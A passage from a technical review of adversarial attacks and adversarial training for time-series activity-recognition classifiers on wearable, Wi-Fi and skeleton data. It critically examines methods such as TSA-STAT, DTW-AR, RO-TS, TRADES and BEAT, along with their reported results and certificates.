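Even so, the smallest distance between windows with different labels doesn't show how many windows the problem affects. WISDM's 1.1 million readings make about 5,500 separate windows, which form millions of pairs with different labels. A few odd windows, such as one from someone who paused on the stairs, are enough to make the smallest distance tiny. If 20 windows have a neighbour from another activity within the budget ε, the wrong labels will barely affect accuracy, but if 2,000 do, they could account for much of the clean loss. To find out, researchers would have to measure the distance from every window to its nearest neighbour with a different label and report how many fall below ε.

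An attack also has to move a window in the right direction to change its activity. Suppose two windows are 2 apart, and an attack moves the first by 2 at a right angle to the line between them. The altered window is then 2 from its original but 2.8 from the other window. In 600 dimensions, almost all directions are nearly at right angles to that line. PGD's direction is based on the network's errors rather than random, but those errors may have little to do with the other activity. But a conflict can begin at a budget of 1, because attacks can then move both windows to the midpoint between them.

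The group's workshop slides, *Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning*, give the smallest normalised distance for every pair of the six WISDM activities. The values run from 0.003 to 0.015, so the furthest pair is five times as far apart as the closest. A single ε small enough for the closest pair would give little protection to activities that are easy to tell apart. However, these figures are minima, so one unusual window could set several of them.

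The WISDM distances also don't explain the group's own training results. Belkhouja and colleagues trained their FGSM and PGD baselines with ε below 1 for the DTW-AR paper and with a limit of 0.4 for TSA-STAT. Two windows that are 2 apart can't meet if each moves by less than 1. The group chose small budgets partly because larger ones lowered accuracy, which fits their argument but also fits every other explanation of the clean loss. The small budgets also weaken the baselines, since those networks learned to resist changes that were already too small to cause errors on most WISDM windows.

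The HAPT comparison by Belkhouja and Doppa has a similar weakness. The changes of 1.5 or more came from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a change that produces a chosen label and has no fixed budget. PGD with an l-infinity budget of 0.4 cannot change any reading by more than 0.4.

### TSA-STAT: limiting the statistics

TSA-STAT lets individual readings change freely but limits how far a window's summary statistics may move. For each channel, Belkhouja and Doppa use the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the readings are) or kurtosis (how heavy their extremes are). They began with nine candidates and dropped those that the attack couldn't hold steady in tests on WISDM. An altered window x′ is allowed if, for every statistic Sᵢ and every channel,

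|Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ

The attack builds x′ from the original readings with a polynomial:

x′ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²

Each reading has its own coefficients. Gradient descent adjusts them for up to 5,000 steps to reduce the sum of two losses. The first measures how far the chosen wrong label's score is below the highest score among the other labels, and it stops falling once the wrong label leads by 20. The second adds up the changes in the statistics.

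For a single window, the fixed change a₀ can produce any signal on its own, so the polynomial doesn't reach any additional adversarial examples, though Belkhouja and Doppa present it as doing so. The polynomial does help when an attacker wants one set of coefficients to work on many windows, because the change can then depend on the window.

None of the chosen statistics depends on the order of the readings. Shuffling the 200 readings in each channel of a HAPT window leaves every statistic unchanged but destroys the movement pattern. An accelerometer recording of someone sitting down, played backwards, looks roughly like one of someone standing up, and HAPT labels the two as different activities. The gyroscope readings would also have to change sign, which could alter their mean. A limit on these statistics can therefore also allow signals from the wrong activity. Belkhouja and Doppa support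 their choice with two-dimensional maps of HAPT and WISDM, in which most TSA-STAT examples lie at least as close to their originals as PGD examples do. But closeness on a map doesn't establish which activity a signal shows.

On HAPT and WISDM, at least 70% of TSA-STAT's adversarial examples produced the chosen wrong label in most settings, including against networks trained on FGSM, PGD or Carlini–Wagner examples. Belkhouja and Doppa built the examples against one ordinary network, with no knowledge of the others. Examples built against each network directly should do at least as well, so these results are good evidence that the other networks were vulnerable. The examples transferred less well to two recurrent networks, with success rates of 37% and 43% on HAPT and 50% and 41% on WISDM.

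For adversarial training, Belkhouja and Doppa add TSA-STAT examples to the training data. They report that this did not lower overall clean accuracy, whereas training on FGSM, PGD or Carlini–Wagner examples did, with FGSM lowering it most. The HAPT and WISDM results appear only in a chart. The two gains given as numbers, from 90% to 97% on synthetic control charts and from 83% to 96% on chlorine measurements, are not from wearable data.

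Removing wrong labels can't explain those gains, because the comparison is with ordinary training, which has no adversarial examples to mislabel. More likely, the extra examples helped a network that had too little data. Belkhouja and Doppa also conclude that TSA-STAT training improves robustness more than earlier methods, but the chart they cite shows accuracy on clean data.

### What the TSA-STAT certificate covers

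TSA-STAT also comes with a certificate, based on random noise. The program adds noise to a window many times and records the network's labels. It does this once with noise that shifts each channel by some average offset, and once with noise that averages zero. If the most common label differs between the two, it declines to certify. Otherwise it takes the frequencies of the two most common labels under the shifted noise, p₁ and p₂, and computes a limit δ on the offset:

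δ² = max over α of (2 / (αS)) · [−ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2 · (½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)))]

S is the sum of all entries in the noise's covariance matrix, and α selects one of a family of measures of the difference between two distributions. If every draw gives the same label, the program certifies the offset it used.

On HAPT, Belkhouja and Doppa report that TSA-STAT training raised certified accuracy by what appear to be 20 percentage points at δ = 0 and 10 at δ = 1. On WISDM, the ordinary network's certified accuracy was 83% at δ = 0 and about 28% at δ = 1.

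Belkhouja and Doppa's proof that the label stays the same covers only a constant offset in each channel, such as a badly calibrated sensor might add. They claim it covers any altered window whose channel means are within δ of the original's. But if an attacker replaces every reading in a walking window with its channel's mean, the means don't change and the movement disappears. A classifier that still labelled the window "walking" would also mislabel people standing still.

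The formula also appears to be wrong, because the proof uses the covariance matrix Σ where the standard formula has its inverse. For two bell curves with the same Σ and an offset μ between them, the standard measure of difference is (α/2) · μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. With one channel and a variance of 0.1, the setting in the HAPT experiment, using the inverse would shrink δ to a tenth of its published value.

If the HAPT readings are in g, an offset of 1.0 on each of two axes can turn the gravity signal of someone standing into that of someone lying down. Any classifier that tells the two postures apart would have to change its label under that offset.

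Sampling also adds some uncertainty, because the certificate has no stated confidence level. If 1,000 draws all give the same label, another label could still occur up to about 0.3% of the time, at 95% confidence. The extension to kurtosis also fails, because it assumes that a function always rises or always falls, when it has a minimum. The HAPT gains are therefore best read as evidence that training made the network steadier under random noise and small offsets.

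### Stretching time: a small DTW example

The statistics in TSA-STAT ignore time order. DTW keeps the order of the readings but lets the timing vary. Let x = (0, 2, 0, 0) be a signal with one peak, such as a footfall, and let z = (0, 0, 1.5, 0) have a slightly lower peak one step later. Comparing the two signals moment by moment gives absolute differences of 0, 2, 1.5 and 0, for a total of 3.5.

DTW may match one reading with several, as long as the matching starts at both beginnings, finishes at both ends and never goes backwards. The cheapest matching comes from a table of running costs:

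C(i, j) = |xᵢ − zⱼ| + the smallest of C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1) and C(i−1, j−1)

| | z₁ = 0 | z₂ = 0 | z₃ = 1.5 | z₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | **0** | **0** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x₂ = 2 | 2 | 2 | **0.5** | 2.5 |
| x₃ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **0.5** |
| x₄ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | **0.5** |

The bold cells show the best alignment, and the last one gives the DTW distance, 0.5. The alignment matches the two peaks, so the delay adds nothing to the distance, which comes only from their difference in height.

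Moment-by-moment matching, along the table's diagonal, is one of the alignments DTW permits, so the DTW distance can never exceed the moment-by-moment total. A DTW limit therefore allows every signal that a moment-by-moment limit of the same size allows. Belkhouja and colleagues prove this and present it as an advantage, because it gives the attacker more adversarial examples to find. But the larger set also contains every wrongly labelled signal in the smaller one, so DTW can reduce the labelling problem only if the limit is tighter or the attack avoids those signals.

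### DTW-AR: one random alignment at a time

DTW-AR pushes its examples away from the region that l2 attacks search. It first picks a random alignment, leaving out extreme ones that match a few readings with very many. Starting from the original window, it then uses gradient descent to minimise

classification loss + α₁ · (distance along the random alignment) − α₂ · (moment-by-moment distance)

The first distance term pulls the signal towards a time-warped copy of itself. With the alignment in the table above, it would pull x towards (0, 0, 2, 0), which has the same peak one step later. The second term rewards a large moment-by-moment distance, so that an ordinary l2 attack can't reach the example.

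Fixing the alignment greatly reduces computation. Computing the full DTW distance takes time proportional to the square of the window's length, and the best alignment changes as the attack proceeds. Computing the distance along one fixed alignment takes time proportional to the length. This distance is never smaller than the DTW distance, so keeping it below δ also keeps the DTW distance below δ. Different random alignments also lead to different adversarial examples. Even with a fixed alignment, generating one targeted example for RacketSports, a dataset of arm movements in racket sports, took about three and a half minutes.

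With full access to the network, DTW-AR produced the chosen wrong label for every window. This result is less impressive because the published algorithm adds distance to the loss instead of enforcing a fixed δ, and an attack without a hard limit can always succeed by making a larger change.

RacketSports is the main wearable dataset in these experiments. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as data from motion sensors on the wrist, with 151 training and 152 test recordings of 30 time steps each. The same paper lists Epilepsy, which contains accelerometer recordings of daily tasks and mimicked seizures. The table gives accuracies from the DTW-AR paper. The last column is for networks trained on simple time-stretched copies of the data, with no attack.

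| Data | Ordinary training, clean | DTW-AR training, clean | DTW-AR training, on DTW-AR examples | Stretched copies, on DTW-AR examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wearable:** RacketSports | 86% | 86% | 92% | 52% |
| **Wearable:** Epilepsy | 95% | 98% | 96% | 26% |
| **Wearable:** ERing (a sensor ring) | 94% | 96% | 99% | 43% |
| **Not wearable motion data:** Heartbeat | 70% | 75% | 96% | 20% |
| **Not wearable motion data:** AtrialFibrillation | 40% | 42% | 82% | 29% |

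DTW-AR training didn't lower clean accuracy on any of these datasets. Accuracy on RacketSports didn't change, and the 3-point gain on Epilepsy is about four of the 138 test recordings. The often-quoted rise from 70% to 75% is on Heartbeat, so it isn't evidence about activity recognition. By comparison, Belkhouja and colleagues report that every l2-based method lowered clean accuracy on at least one dataset.

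The scores under attack overstate the network's robustness. On RacketSports, the network classified 92% of attacked recordings correctly but only 86% of clean ones, and on Heartbeat the figures were 96% and 75%. Leaving every recording unchanged would have caused more errors than the attack did.

The choice of test examples explains at least part of this. For their main robustness chart, Belkhouja and colleagues used examples that had already fooled the undefended network, and they report no new attack on the defended one. An adaptive attacker would have built new examples against the defended network's weights. The network may also have learned to recognise the attack's changes to the signal. These changes depend on the correct label, so a network that has seen many of them can sometimes predict the label from the changes. Belkhouja and colleagues kept ε small for FGSM and PGD partly to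 avoid this problem, but their own examples could have it too.

The finding that FGSM and PGD examples almost never fooled the DTW-AR network has the same weakness, because those examples were also chosen for fooling the undefended network. The result suggests some protection beyond the attack used in training, but a PGD attack remade against the DTW-AR network with a larger budget might well have succeeded.

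The results in the other direction are stronger. Belkhouja and colleagues tested DTW-AR examples on recurrent networks that the attack had no access to. On RacketSports, the examples produced the chosen label 91% of the time against an ordinary network and 85% against a PGD-trained one. On Epilepsy, the rates were 89% and 75%. PGD training at these small budgets therefore gave little protection against changes in timing. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* also notes that adversarial training often protects poorly against unfamiliar attacks.

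### Does DTW separate activities better?

The case for DTW rests on the claim that it puts recordings of the same activity closer together than l2 distance does. Belkhouja and colleagues illustrate this with maps of synthetic control charts, which aren't movement data. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a more direct test, because it simply copies the label of the closest training recording. *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018) reports its accuracy with l2 distance and with two versions of DTW:

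| Wearable dataset | l2 distance | DTW, each channel aligned separately | DTW, all channels aligned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RacketSports | 86.8% | 84.2% | 80.3% |
| Epilepsy | 66.7% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| BasicMotions (smartwatch) | 67.5% | 100% | 97.5% |

DTW is far better on two datasets and slightly worse on RacketSports, where the differences are only four and ten test recordings. Its advantage probably depends on how well the recordings line up in time. A window of walking data can begin at any point in a stride, so l2 distance may compare one person's footfall with another's mid-step.

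The Epilepsy results also differ from those in the DTW-AR paper, which reports only 56% accuracy for the same kind of classifier with DTW. Belkhouja and colleagues limited how far the alignment could stretch, which may account for some of the difference. They use the 56% figure to argue that such data need neural networks, but their own network, at 95%, does no better than the archive's simple classifier.

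DTW can't move sitting and standing further apart, because stretching a flat signal in time leaves it flat. Matching two flat signals moment by moment already gives the smallest total difference, so the DTW distance equals the ordinary one.

In other cases, DTW may discard information that a model needs. Falling and deliberately lying down can end in the same posture, and speed helps distinguish them. If the distance largely ignores speed, a slow version of a fall could count as a harmless variation, and the network could be trained to keep the label "fall". Limits on how far an alignment may stretch reduce this risk, but the right limit probably differs between activities.

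### RO-TS: using every alignment

DTW depends only on the best alignment, and a small change in the signal can make a different alignment the best. This makes it awkward for gradient methods. In their paper on RO-TS, Belkhouja and colleagues use the global alignment kernel instead, which adds up all possible alignments:

k(x, x′) = sum over all alignments π of exp(−d_π(x, x′) / ν)

Here d_π is the total distance along alignment π, and ν controls how quickly an alignment's contribution to k falls as d_π grows. The corresponding distance is −ν · ln k. If there were only three alignments, with distances 0.5, 3.5 and 4, and ν were 1, k would be 0.607 + 0.030 + 0.018 = 0.655. The distance would be 0.42, a little below the DTW distance of 0.5. The two distances get closer as ν shrinks.

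RO-TS puts this distance into the min-max problem as a penalty:

minimise over θ, and maximise over every aᵢ, the average of [L(θ, xᵢ + aᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · ln k(xᵢ, xᵢ + aᵢ)]

The change aᵢ to window i has no fixed limit ε. Instead, it incurs a penalty that grows with distance and is weighted by λ.

Computing k exactly takes time proportional to the square of the window's length, and training would need it at every step. RO-TS samples a few alignments instead. A sample gives an unbiased estimate of the sum, but the gradient of ln k is the gradient of k divided by k, and dividing by a noisy number introduces a bias. For example, if k is really 1 and the samples give 0.5 or 1.5 equally often, the samples average 1 but their reciprocals average 1.33. RO-TS therefore keeps a running average for each training window and divides by that:

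new average = (1 − β) · old average + β · new sample

In each step, the program draws 10 to 25 windows and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on their altered versions. It then samples new alignments, updates the running averages and adjusts the alterations to raise the loss again. Each window keeps its alteration between steps, so the attack adapts as the network changes. Belkhouja and colleagues prove that the method converges, but the proof assumes that training can't get stuck in a poor solution, which isn't generally true of neural networks. Training settled within about 150 steps on most datasets.

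Belkhouja and colleagues say they sampled 15% of all alignments, which can't be literally correct because two 30-step RacketSports recordings have about 10²¹ alignments. They presumably sampled from a much smaller set chosen in advance.

The most informative experiment compares two runs of RO-TS that differ only in the distance. On RacketSports, the network trained with the kernel kept clearly higher accuracy under attack than the one trained with l2 distance. The kernel also did better on ERing and on ECG5000, a set of heart recordings, but the two distances gave similar results on two other datasets outside wearables. The values appear only in charts, and the text gives no figures for clean accuracy.

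The RacketSports result is surprising because DTW had no advantage there in the nearest-neighbour test. The penalty may partly explain this. Belkhouja and colleagues report a single λ for all their experiments, but the two distances have different scales, so the same λ may have allowed much larger changes in one run than in the other. A fairer comparison would tune λ separately for each distance and plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy.

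RO-TS also did better in most cases than training on FGSM or PGD examples. The test attacks were FGSM, PGD and random noise, so the kernel-trained network resisted ordinary attacks it hadn't trained on. However, the baselines again used ε below 1, and the paper doesn't state whether the attacks were remade for each network. Either could skew the comparison.

### Later work by other groups

No independent group appears to have repeated the three training experiments, though others have adopted parts of the approach. *TSFool* (2022) used DTW to compare attacks on a set of heart recordings and found an average distance of 1.17 for PGD examples and 0.64 for its own. But the change of distance hasn't become standard. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (2024) still measured attack size by l2 distance across 128 general time-series datasets.

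*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) is the most substantial follow-up and presents the first certificate for DTW distance. It covers anomaly detection, which flags unusual stretches of a signal, and its experiments don't use wearable data. It also provides independent evidence that the DTW-AR attack works. On one dataset, the attack cut an undefended detector's F1 from 0.68 to 0.08. Under the same attack, a detector with an l2 certificate scored 0.76, and one with the DTW certificate scored 0.95.

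The method begins with randomised smoothing, which gives an l2 radius r within which the answer can't change. Liu and colleagues then work out how small the DTW distance to a signal outside that radius could be. For each moment, they find the largest difference between the signal and its own readings a few steps earlier or later. M is the largest of these differences, and R is the square root of the sum of their squares. The certified DTW radius is

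√(M² + r² − R²) − M if r is larger than R, and 0 otherwise

Suppose smoothing gives an r of 1.2 for a window with one channel and 50 readings. If the signal varies by 0.05 around each moment, R is 0.35 and the certified radius is 1.10. If it varies by 0.2, R is 1.41 and there is no certificate. A small shift in time produces a large l2 change in a signal that changes quickly, and that change may fall outside the region that smoothing protects.

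Adding more noise involves the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy. On a spacecraft dataset, raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.0 increased the share of windows with a certificate from 51% to 72% but lowered F1 from 0.96 to 0.91. Liu and colleagues leave classification to future work. If their method carries over to activity recognition, it will probably certify sitting and lying much more easily than walking.

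## Can the loss of clean accuracy be reduced?

Developers can usually recover clean accuracy by giving up some robustness, for example by training against weaker attacks. A better method improves either clean accuracy or robustness without reducing the other. A small loss of clean accuracy doesn't by itself show that a method is better, because a defence that barely changes the model also has little effect on its accuracy.

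Most of the evidence comes from images or other kinds of activity data. WearGuard is the only newer defence with published tests on inertial sensors.

### Smaller and more realistic budgets

The simplest way to reduce the loss is to train with a smaller perturbation budget ε. Fewer windows from different activities then have overlapping perturbation ranges, so the network is less likely to misclassify clean windows, but it learns to resist only smaller perturbations.

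In *Defending Black-Box Skeleton-Based Human Activity Classifiers*, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used skeleton data, which record the positions of a person's joints over time. When they raised the training budget from 0.005 to 0.05 for one network, attacks succeeded less often, but clean accuracy fell.

Developers can also restrict the kind of change an attacker may make. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) did this for two radiation monitors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Noise from the particle beam affects both monitors at once, so the attacker could add a shared change of up to 0.10 standard deviations and a separate change of up to 0.02 to each. An ordinary network kept its label on 79.4% of 296 test windows under this attack, compared with 66.9% when the attacker could change every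 reading independently by up to 0.12.

Training against the unrestricted attack would teach the network to resist changes that real noise can't produce, and might lower clean accuracy for no benefit. Attacks on wearable data could need a similar restriction, since a phone slipping in a pocket affects all three acceleration axes together.

An attack can also look stronger than it is if it ignores preprocessing. The CERN system standardises each window separately, so every valid input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Attacks on the standardised numbers usually break this rule. One such attack appeared to leave only 9.5% of labels unchanged, but the figure was 76.7% when Fink and colleagues ran its examples through the full system. A HAR program that standardises each window could make the same mistake by training on such examples.

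### Fine-tuning, mixed batches and rising budgets

Fink and colleagues also fine-tuned a normally trained network on PGD examples. At their largest budget, the share of windows that kept their label rose from 39.2% to 57.8%. Clean accuracy went from 93.9% to 94.3%, a difference of about one window. They report that fine-tuning did better on both measures than full adversarial training.

Robust accuracy here counts any window whose predicted label the attack can't change, even if that label is wrong. About 6% of windows were misclassified before the attack, so the gain in correctly classified windows could be from about 13 to 25 points. Even the lower figure would be a real gain, with no visible loss of clean accuracy.

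Gopalakrishnan and Hailes fine-tuned Wi-Fi models in a similar way and tested them with a strong version of PGD at about three times the budget used in training. Clean accuracy stayed high overall. Robustness varied by task and was nearly complete for identifying people.

Another control is the share of clean inputs in training, the α in Goodfellow and colleagues' formula. *SecureSense* compared a variant trained on clean recordings and FGSM examples with one trained on noisy recordings and FGSM examples, both using Wi-Fi data. The first had the highest clean accuracy of the variants tested, 98.1%, and the second had the lowest, 91.7%. Under FGSM, the first was also more accurate at an ε of 0.1, but slightly less accurate at 0.3, with 58.3% against 61.7%.

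These results may not be reliable. In a second experiment, with random budgets, the same clean-and-FGSM mixture averaged 43.3% under FGSM. A mixture of clean and noisy recordings, which had done worst under FGSM in the first experiment, averaged 84.1%. Training on noise shouldn't protect against FGSM better than training on FGSM does, so either the training was very unstable or some rows in the paper are mislabeled.

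AdvProp also mixes clean and attacked inputs, but it keeps separate batch normalisation averages for each because the two have different distributions. Batch normalisation, used in many networks, rescales internal values using averages over a batch. *Deep learning for time series classification* (2020) describes how AdvProp raised clean accuracy on images and applies the method to time series. But a deployed watch has no label showing whether a window is under attack. If it always uses the clean averages, it may keep the accuracy but lose much of the protection.

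Developers can also raise the budget gradually, which researchers call curriculum training. For a final ε of 0.1, training might begin at 0 and add 0.002 after each pass through the data, reaching full strength after 50 passes. Early in training, the network hasn't learned what distinguishes the activities, and a strong attack can hide the differences. Starting with weak attacks lets the network learn them first. The final objective is the same, so a schedule can help the network find a better solution but can't remove a loss that comes from overlapping activities.

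Alam (2026) presented a poster on curriculum training, *Adversarial Robustness in Time Series Classification*, at a symposium of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July. The conference listing gives no results, and the title doesn't mention wearables or clean accuracy, so the effect of a rising budget on inertial data remains unknown.

### TRADES and its weight

TRADES gives developers a more precise control. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the errors under attack into two groups. The first contains inputs that the model misclassifies even without an attack. The second contains inputs that it classifies correctly without an attack, but that lie so close to a boundary between classes that a permitted change can alter the prediction. The earlier example of 1,000 windows had 50 errors of the first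 kind and 475 of the second.

TRADES has one term for each group:

minimise over θ the average of [ L(f(x), y) + β · the maximum of L(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ within the budget ]

Here f(x) is the model's output for the clean window and f(x′) its output for the attacked one. The first term rewards correct answers on clean data. The second penalises any difference between the two outputs, with a weight of β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ. The penalty is often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

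Suppose there are two activities, and model P gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on a clean window and 0.6 under attack, while model Q gives it 0.7 and 0.65. P has a clean loss of 0.11 and a penalty of 0.23, and Q has a clean loss of 0.36 and a penalty of 0.01. When the penalty is weighted by β = 1, the total loss is 0.33 for P and 0.36 for Q, so training favors P. At β = 6, the totals are 1.46 and 0.39, so it favors Q. Q's predictions change less under attack, but Q is less confident on clean windows, and on harder ones this can lead to a wrong answer.

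TRADES is ordinary training when β = 0. If β is very large, the network can best reduce the total loss by giving every window nearly the same output, which is consistent but useless for distinguishing activities.

The second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use the correct label. Suppose a window labeled "sitting" looks like standing because the wearer was fidgeting. Ordinary adversarial training trains the model to output "sitting" for every attacked version of that window, while the TRADES penalty only trains it to give the same output for all of them. TRADES might therefore lose less clean accuracy on ambiguous windows, though nobody appears to have tested this on wearable data.

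Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR10 with ten values of β and attacked them with 20-step PGD. The last column below shows the points of robust accuracy gained per point of clean accuracy lost at each increase in β.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 2.7 |
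| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 0.7 |

The first gains in robustness reduce clean accuracy only slightly, but further gains reduce it more. Raising β from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by more than it raises robust accuracy. A study that reports only one setting, as *Adar* did, can't show how much clean accuracy its model would lose or regain if the setting changed.

The clean accuracy lost for a given gain in robustness also depends on the data. On the MNIST digits, changing β over the same range lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the task being easier. The loss may also be small for telling walking from lying, but larger for telling the two stair activities apart.

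Varying β in TRADES trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, but TRADES may also offer a better trade-off than ordinary adversarial training. On a larger CIFAR10 network, TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' method. Raising β to 6 lowered clean accuracy to 84.9% and raised robust accuracy to 56.6%.

Results on other data are less consistent. For the small Wi-Fi networks on UT-HAR, TRADES was clearly better than plain adversarial training. For detecting unusual events in video, *FrameShield* (2025) found that TRADES slightly improved clean performance but noticeably reduced robustness on every dataset, so it exchanged one for the other. On the skeleton dataset NTU60, Wang and colleagues found that TRADES gave lower clean accuracy than plain adversarial training for all four networks they tried, by 1.0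 to 4.1 points.

Developers also need a strong attack to choose β. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES can seem more robust than it is. If PGD overstates robustness more at some values of β than at others, developers will choose the wrong value from the sweep.

### Stopping before the network overfits

If adversarial training goes on too long, robust accuracy on new data may peak and then fall while robust accuracy on the training data continues to rise. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) studied this problem, called robust overfitting, in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. The late decline in Lee and colleagues' image experiments is an example.

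With early stopping, the program attacks a separate validation set after each pass and keeps the weights with the highest robust accuracy. This takes no extra training, only the time to run the attacks. It doesn't directly protect clean accuracy, which may still be rising when robust accuracy peaks. But the developer can use the extra robustness to lower β or ε, which recovers some clean accuracy while keeping the model at least as robust as it would be without early stopping.

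For wearables, the validation data should come from people who are in neither the training set nor the test set. If it consists of other windows from the training volunteers, it may not reveal that the network is memorising how those people move. HAPT has only 21 training volunteers, so setting aside four would leave 17. Choosing the stopping point on the test set would keep all 21 for training but overstate the final result. No wearable study appears to have measured robust overfitting.

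### Unlabelled and generated data

More data can improve both clean and robust accuracy when clean accuracy falls because there are too few training examples. The extra data don't always need labels, since the second term of TRADES can use unlabelled inputs directly, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

Raghunathan and colleagues go further with robust self-training. They first train an ordinary model, f₀, and use it to label the unlabelled inputs. They then train a robust model on both sets:

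(1 − λ) · average over labelled inputs of [L(f(x), y) + β · penalty] + λ · average over unlabelled inputs u of [L(f(u), f₀(u)) + β · penalty]

Here λ is the weight of the unlabelled data, and the penalty comes from TRADES. The robust model has to stay close to the ordinary model on ordinary inputs, which protects its clean accuracy.

In the earlier example with three weights, one extra training example moved the fitted weights from (0, 0, 2) to (0.55, 0.55, 2) and doubled the error. Unlabelled data would show that the second input varies ten times as much as the first. We could then choose the model that fits the new example while changing the ordinary predictions least. Most of the change would then be in the first weight, giving (1, 0.1, 2), which are exactly the correct weights.

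Ideally, adversarial training would not reduce clean accuracy at all. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training doesn't raise the clean error, but only for linear problems without noise. They also found that it improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR10.

In image classification, clean and robust accuracy have risen together. The model leading RobustBench's main CIFAR10 track in July 2026 beats Mądry and colleagues' network by about 6 percentage points in clean accuracy and 31 in robust accuracy. Much larger networks and very large sets of generated images both contributed, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of data alone.

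Unlabelled movement data are easy to collect because a watch records all day. But everyday recordings include activities that the model has no label for. An ordinary HAPT model would have to label cycling as one of the activities it was trained on, and the robust model would learn to predict that wrong label even under attack. It would also learn the ordinary model's errors between sitting and standing. Nobody appears to have tried robust self-training on inertial data.

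Developers can also train on altered copies of their existing recordings. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* developed five methods of this kind for general time series. The most demanding needs 14% more computation than usual, and a combination of methods needs less than a third of the computation of PGD training. But such copies don't target the model's current weaknesses. In the DTW-AR experiments, training on stretched copies protected far less than training on attacks did.

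A third source is a generative model. In *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data*, Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues (2026) tested Attack-AAIRS, a method they first presented at a conference in 2023. It uses skeletons extracted from laser scans to identify nine people by the way they walk, not to recognize their activities.

Attack-AAIRS starts with a network that generates realistic skeletons of each person. It then adjusts this generator so that its output fools the classifier but stays close to the skeletons it first produced, and trains the classifier on real skeletons and these generated attacks. Because the generator isn't limited to small changes to recorded skeletons, it can produce more varied examples from a small dataset.

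Clean accuracy rose from 66.5% to 71.5% for a classifier that had trained only on real data. The share of attacks that failed rose by 7 points under FGSM and 8 under PGD. But Zalameda and colleagues count every wrong answer as a successful attack, including skeletons the classifier had misclassified before the attack. About 5 points of each gain may therefore come from better clean accuracy, and only 2 or 3 from greater resistance to attack.

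The gain in clean accuracy probably came from having more data. A classifier trained on ordinary generated skeletons, with no attacks, already reached 72.2%. Adding the generated attacks raised this to 72.7%, a difference well within the variation between test runs, and improved robustness by 5 to 6 points under FGSM and PGD. This comparison is better evidence that generated attacks can add some robustness without a visible loss of clean accuracy, although the effect is small.

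### Consistency training on Wi-Fi

*SecureSense* also proposes a defence of its own, which resembles TRADES. For each Wi-Fi recording, it creates an FGSM example and a noisy copy, and averages the model's probabilities for all three versions. Training then minimises

L(clean) + ⅓ · [KL(p_clean ‖ p̄) + KL(p_FGSM ‖ p̄) + KL(p_noise ‖ p̄)]

where p̄ is the average. The first term keeps the clean answer correct, and the others pull all three answers together. Training takes about three times as long as ordinary training, and the finished model needs no extra computation.

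On six activities, clean accuracy rose from 96.6% to 98.1%, a gain of at most about seven test recordings. On a second task, identifying 12 people by their walk, it rose from 91.2% to 95.8%. Under FGSM at an ε of 0.1, activity recognition accuracy rose from 35.6% to 98.5%.

That last figure is higher than the clean accuracy, the same problem as in the DTW-AR results, and here too the network may have learned to recognise the attack's changes. The main tests use only FGSM, random noise and a combination of the two, so they don't rule out the weakness to PGD seen in FGSM-trained image networks. The clean results are credible for that dataset, but the claim of strong robustness with no loss of clean accuracy still needs to be tested with PGD or a stronger attack.

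### BEAT on skeleton data

Wang and colleagues tested their own method, BEAT, against more powerful attacks. BEAT leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds five small networks after it. Each network takes the classifier's scores as input and produces a correction, which BEAT adds to those scores. BEAT then averages the five results to get its final answer. Because the original scores still contribute to that answer, clean accuracy is unlikely to fall much.

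To train the small networks, BEAT samples altered movements close to each real one. It measures how close they are by comparing bone lengths and the position, velocity and acceleration of every joint, so it favours changes that a body could make. Wearable data don't include bone lengths, so a version for inertial sensors would need another way to describe plausible movement.

Across three datasets and four classifiers, clean accuracy ranged from 0.9 points below to 0.6 points above that of ordinary training. The table shows results on NTU60. Attack success is the share of correctly classified movements whose classification SMART, a gradient attack designed for skeletons, could change in 1,000 steps.

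| Classifier | Clean: ordinary | Clean: TRADES | Clean: BEAT | Attack success: ordinary | Attack success: TRADES | Attack success: BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 76.8% | 71.4% | 76.5% | 100% | 100% | 63.0% |
| CTR-GCN | 82.9% | 79.6% | 82.8% | 100% | 100% | 73.2% |
| SGN | 86.2% | 82.3% | 86.1% | 100% | 100% | 40.1% |
| MS-G3D | 89.4% | 85.2% | 88.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 32.3% |

TRADES reduced clean accuracy by 3 to 5 points without improving robustness to the SMART attack. The comparison puts TRADES at a disadvantage because it trained on 20-step attacks with a small budget, while SMART ran for 1,000 steps at its default settings.

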